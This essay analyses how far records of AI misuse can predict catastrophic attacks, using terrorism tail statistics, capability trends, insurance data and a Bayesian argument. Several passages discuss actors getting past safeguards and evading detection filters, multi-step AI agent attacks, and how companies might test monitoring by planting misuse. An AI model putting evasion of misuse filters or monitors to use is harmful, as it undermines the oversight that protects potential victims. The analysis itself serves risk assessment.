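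They fitted curves only to the attacks above a minimum size, usually ten deaths, because the many small attacks are little help in estimating the shape of the tail. The power law had a tail exponent of 1.4. (They report 2.4, which is the exponent for the probability of exactly x deaths, while 1.4 is the exponent for at least x.) To find out how much the answer depended on which attacks happened to occur, they drew 10,000 random samples from the list, allowing repeats, and refitted the curve to each. Under the power law, each attack had on average a 27 in a million chance of being at least as deadly as September 11. Over 13,274 attacks, that makes 0.36 expected events, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.36) ≈ 30%.

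| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Power law, from ten deaths up | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, with the minimum size estimated each time | 35% | 18% to 67% |

Statistical tests could not distinguish between the three kinds of curve. The curves nearly coincide over the sizes on record but diverge at the larger sizes that the extrapolation is meant to cover. The results also depended on where the tail started. When the computer chose the starting point, the tail began at four or five deaths in 15% of the samples, and those tails were much heavier.

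All this uncertainty arose from extrapolating by a factor of 5.5, from 500 deaths to 2,749, using data on thousands of attacks. Going from the $30 million Taiwanese deepfake fraud to California's $1 billion threshold requires extrapolating by a factor of 33, and analysts have far fewer misuse cases with reliable loss figures.

Even wide intervals can understate the uncertainty. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In two of their six set-ups, intervals that should have contained it 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

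In a separate reply under the same title, White (2013) suggests that different processes may produce attacks of different sizes and types, in which case small attacks would be a poor guide to large ones. Clauset and Woodard respond in their *Rejoinder* (2013) that the sizes of attacks worldwide form a surprisingly smooth distribution, which suggests that the frequency of small attacks does carry information about large ones. They also favour the power law because researchers have proposed mechanisms that would produce it, whereas the other curves only fit the data.

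Nobody has shown a similar regularity across AI misuse, and fraud and biological attacks have few causes in common, so there is no reason to fit one curve to both. Extrapolation is more reliable when researchers can generate as much data as they need. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's answers to tested requests to predict its worst behaviour on untested ones.

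### When the process keeps changing

Clauset and Woodard assume that whatever produces terrorist attacks stays roughly the same, which they say is unlikely in the long run. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed near 8%. In their forecast for 2012 to 2021, they therefore kept the shape of the tail and varied the number of attacks. The chance of another attack as deadly as September 11 was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000, where each range reflects the different curves used for the tail.

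White shows how badly a changing process can mislead a forecaster. In 1864 nobody had assassinated a US president, so a forecaster relying on history alone would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. Assassins had killed three presidents by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 relying on the previous 40 years would have expected about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was one.

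AI changes faster than either. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these time horizons, measured largely on software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year. The standard example of an AI-run attack is still the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, and time horizons would have grown roughly 17-fold since then.

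The trend itself looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although one kind of error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. It is less clear what a longer horizon means for misuse. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An AI that can do tasks ten times longer isn't necessarily ten times more dangerous, and a software test can't measure progress at laboratory work.

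Any growth in the danger weakens the evidence from the quiet years. Suppose, for illustration, that it triples every year. The four years are then worth only

1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 ≈ 1.5 years

at the latest year's level of danger. The rule of three now allows about 2 attacks a year instead of 0.75, and about 6 in the year to come. A limit that high is useless for planning.

Harm might also jump suddenly. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which harm stays at zero until some quantity passes a critical value, then becomes very large. In this model, the chance of an enormous loss is nearly the same as the chance of passing that value. Records from below the critical value would show no harm, however severe the harm above it. Perrier uses no data and assumes the jump. The paper also leaves open what the quantity is, though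 it suggests computing power and the strength of malicious attacks, among other possibilities. It shows that a sudden catastrophe could follow a record of no harm, but not that one is likely.

A more concrete reason to expect a steep rise is that an attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If an AI agent has to complete ten steps in a row and has a 50% chance at each, a record of 1,000 attempts would contain about one success. At 90% per step, about 35% of attempts would succeed.

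But a step that AI doesn't help with, such as laboratory work, could still keep the danger low. So anyone arguing for a jump needs to list the steps and measure how well AI performs each one. Otherwise the same argument applies equally well to any technology that improves.

### When safeguards remove the evidence

In Anthropic's September 2026 report, the misuse cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The company's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, appear in only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or people may have misused them without Anthropic noticing.

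Some evidence suggests the safeguards work. Anthropic's filters apparently kept the bird flu researcher, who wanted more capable AI, on its weakest models. The Russian-speaking criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model tried more than a dozen ways to get access and failed. Anthropic also says its safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks, though it has an obvious interest in that being true.

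Undetected misuse is hard to rule out, because a company often uses the same filters to block misuse and to detect it. Someone who gets past a filter can therefore also stay out of the record. The report also covers only a selection of cases, so a model's absence from it doesn't show that nobody misused that model.

Limited access may also account for part of the gap, because a model that few people can use will produce few cases of misuse even if its safeguards are poor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how Anthropic at first restricted Mythos so that defenders could fix their software, and how national security concerns then blocked or delayed wider releases.

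Different evidence would support each explanation. If the safeguards worked, Anthropic should have logs of many blocked attempts on its strongest models, and some of the same actors should turn up later on weaker ones. If misuse went unseen, police, victims or other companies should eventually come across cases that Anthropic missed.

A company could also plant realistic misuse in its own traffic and count how much of it staff catch. If staff have found no real cases, the rule of three allows for an average of up to three detections. There could then be up to 3/d real cases, where d is the share of planted cases that staff catch. That limit is about 3 real cases if they catch 90% of the planted ones, and 30 if they catch 10%. The planted cases would have to be as well hidden as real ones, or the test would overstate the share of real cases that staff catch.

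Safeguards have probably prevented some misuse, since at least a few actors are known to have tried to get stronger models and failed, but how much is unknown. To the extent that safeguards held misuse down, the record understates what would happen if somebody stole such a model or released an equally capable one for anyone to download. If misuse instead went undetected, the record understates what is happening now.

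Terrorism data have a similar gap. Clauset and Woodard point out that their database contains only attacks that happened, so their probabilities already include the effect of past prevention efforts. Those probabilities would not apply if the efforts stopped.

### When actors respond to what is blocked and published

People who misuse AI pay attention to defenders. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates appeared to collect submissions to bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, and use them to prepare attacks on specific targets. Within a year of describing a largely automated method of attack in November 2025, Anthropic found every class of attacker using something similar. The attackers may have copied the method from Anthropic's description, but free tools such as PentAGI also provide much the same method.

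Adaptation spoils the simplest use of a risk factor, which is to assume that blocking it removes the harm that went with it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 successful attacks use one method, and a company blocks it completely. If nobody adapts, successes fall by 80%. But if three-quarters of the blocked attackers switch to a second method that works half as often, the number of successes left is

20 + 80 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 50

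so the block achieves a 50% reduction. Meanwhile the first method vanishes from the records, and an analyst who tracks only that method will conclude that the problem is solved.

Warning signs also become less useful once they are published. If a company announces that it looks for accounts that ask about explosives and crowded places in the same week, careful actors will split those questions between two accounts. To extrapolate from a risk factor, an analyst needs to know how easily actors can avoid it. A fraudster can reword a request in seconds, but someone whose plan requires a dangerous virus still has to obtain one.

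### A forecast of recorded incidents

A statistical forecast from January 2026 projects that the AI Incident Database will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030, with misuse among the fastest-growing categories. That would be growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years.

The forecasters fitted a curve to yearly totals since the 1990s, allowing the count to grow by a constant factor each year, with a change in that factor around 2021. They gave recent years more weight and used thousands of random variations of the model to produce a range of forecasts. To test the method, they predicted the totals for 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. It did not beat a simple extension of the recent average in every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. A test on three years is limited evidence that the method can predict the next five.

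The forecasters state that they are predicting the number of recorded incidents, not the amount of harm, so changes in reporting would also affect the count. They also assume in their model that growth will not level off and that no new policy will slow it.

Even if we could perfectly forecast the number of recorded incidents, we would learn little about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the database now records 1,000 frauds a year of at least $10,000 each.

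| Recorded frauds a year by 2030 | Billion-dollar frauds a year if the exponent is 1.0 | If the exponent is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| 11,000 | 0.11 | 0.0011 |

The answer less than doubles from the bottom of the forecast to the top, but it changes a hundredfold between the two exponents. The forecast would help a regulator decide how many staff to hire to read incident reports, but someone worried about the largest losses should focus on measuring severity.

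### What insurers infer from rates and losses

Insurers have more reason than most to care about rare, extreme losses, because one very large claim can use up the premiums from thousands of policies with no claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines two trends: incidents per use are falling, while the largest losses are growing.

The first trend comes from an index of AI incidents and an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew about 100% a year and use grew about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents rose by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 and use by a factor of 4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

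The insurers' report describes these data as too noisy, and the period as too short, for strong conclusions. The index of use also includes the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and an AI agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot on a single job. Some of the growth in "use" may therefore come from more text per job, not more jobs. The index also mixes misuse with other harmful output, so scams could have become more common per use while chatbots' mistakes became rarer.

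The report gives examples of the second trend. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, which the company said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since brought wrongful-death suits that could each settle for millions. These examples are mostly malfunctions, so they are weak evidence about misuse, and they were chosen to illustrate the point.

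More incidents would tend to produce larger maximum losses even if AI had become no more dangerous per incident. When losses follow a power law with exponent a, the typical largest loss grows in proportion to the number of incidents raised to the power 1/a. With an exponent of 1.2 and four times as many incidents, the largest loss would be about 4^(1/1.2) ≈ 3.2 times bigger. To show that the tail itself has become heavier, the insurers would need evidence that the share of incidents above some fixed loss, such as $10 million, has risen. They don't have the data for that yet, and pooling insurers' claims, as their report recommends, would be a good way to get it.

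If both trends are real, very large incidents can become more common even as the rate of incidents per use falls. Suppose incidents per use fall by 80%, the share of incidents that exceed $1 billion rises tenfold, and use grows twentyfold. The number of billion-dollar incidents then rises by a factor of 0.2 × 10 × 20 = 40. Society is in more danger of a very large incident, even though someone who uses AI once is less likely to experience an ordinary one.

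The insurers conclude that past losses can't be their main guide, because actuarial models will lag behind AI that changes every few months. They propose setting prices partly by testing each system before it causes a loss. Some of them work for companies that hope to sell such insurance, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious but manageable. They also concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, which is the part that matters here.

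### Whether modest harm so far is reassuring

On one reading of the record, estimates of catastrophic risk should come down, because hundreds of millions of people have used capable AI for years, many with bad intentions, and the result has been a great deal of fraud but no catastrophe. On the opposite reading, the estimates should hardly change, because the models and people in the record are not the ones likely to cause a catastrophe.

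How much a period without an attack should change someone's estimate depends on which possibilities they are considering. Suppose someone thinks AI misuse is equally likely to cause attacks above California's threshold at an average rate of one every two years or one a century. Four years without such an attack have a 14% chance under the first rate and a 96% chance under the second, so the probability of the higher rate should fall from 50% to about 12%. If the choice is between once a decade and once a century, it should fall only to 41%. If the higher rate would begin only with next year's models, it should stay at 50%. People who disagree about what the record shows may be considering different possibilities.

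The best argument for the reassuring view draws on medium-sized attacks as well as on the absence of catastrophes. With a tail exponent of 1.0, there should be about ten attacks that cost at least $100 million for every one that costs at least $1 billion. If an analyst could establish that no AI-assisted attack had reached $100 million in four years, the rule of three would put the upper limit for attacks of that size at 0.75 a year. The limit for billion-dollar attacks would then be 0.075 a year, a tenth of what the absence of catastrophes alone allows. With an exponent of 1.4, it would be 0.03. The argument assumes that medium and very large attacks follow the same distribution. It also requires someone to have added up the losses, which nobody has done for the supplier breaches in Anthropic's report.

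Those who find the record reassuring would also have to show that people who wanted to cause mass harm had access to capable models and tried to use them. If nobody tried, the lack of incidents is evidence only about people's motives, not about AI. They would also have to show that a serious attempt would have been discovered. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents say whether they have been burgled with one where only 10% do. If no burglaries are reported in either, we can be confident that burglary is rare in the first city but not in the second. Finally, they would have to explain why the next few years should resemble the last four, when the tools may improve tenfold in a single year.

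Those who find the record uninformative also need to name what has been missing so far, whether it is a capability, a kind of actor or a way around some barrier, and say how anyone would know that it had arrived. "The models weren't good enough yet" can explain any number of years without catastrophe, so it is testable only if someone adds which test a model would have to pass and what should happen after it does. To be consistent, they also can't raise their estimate of catastrophic risk when deepfake scams increase if they won't lower it when the record is mild.

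The evidence for the reassuring view is stronger for hacking than for biology. Google's researchers could draw on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, many attackers clearly had access to capable models, and companies tend to notice when their systems stop working. This is a reason to doubt high estimates of the damage criminals could have done with the AI of the past few years. For biological attacks, the public evidence from real use consists mainly of five research projects with no known intent to harm. Groups like Aum Shinrikyo are so rare that there may not have been one that tried to use AI in four years, and in that case both sides would have predicted no attack.
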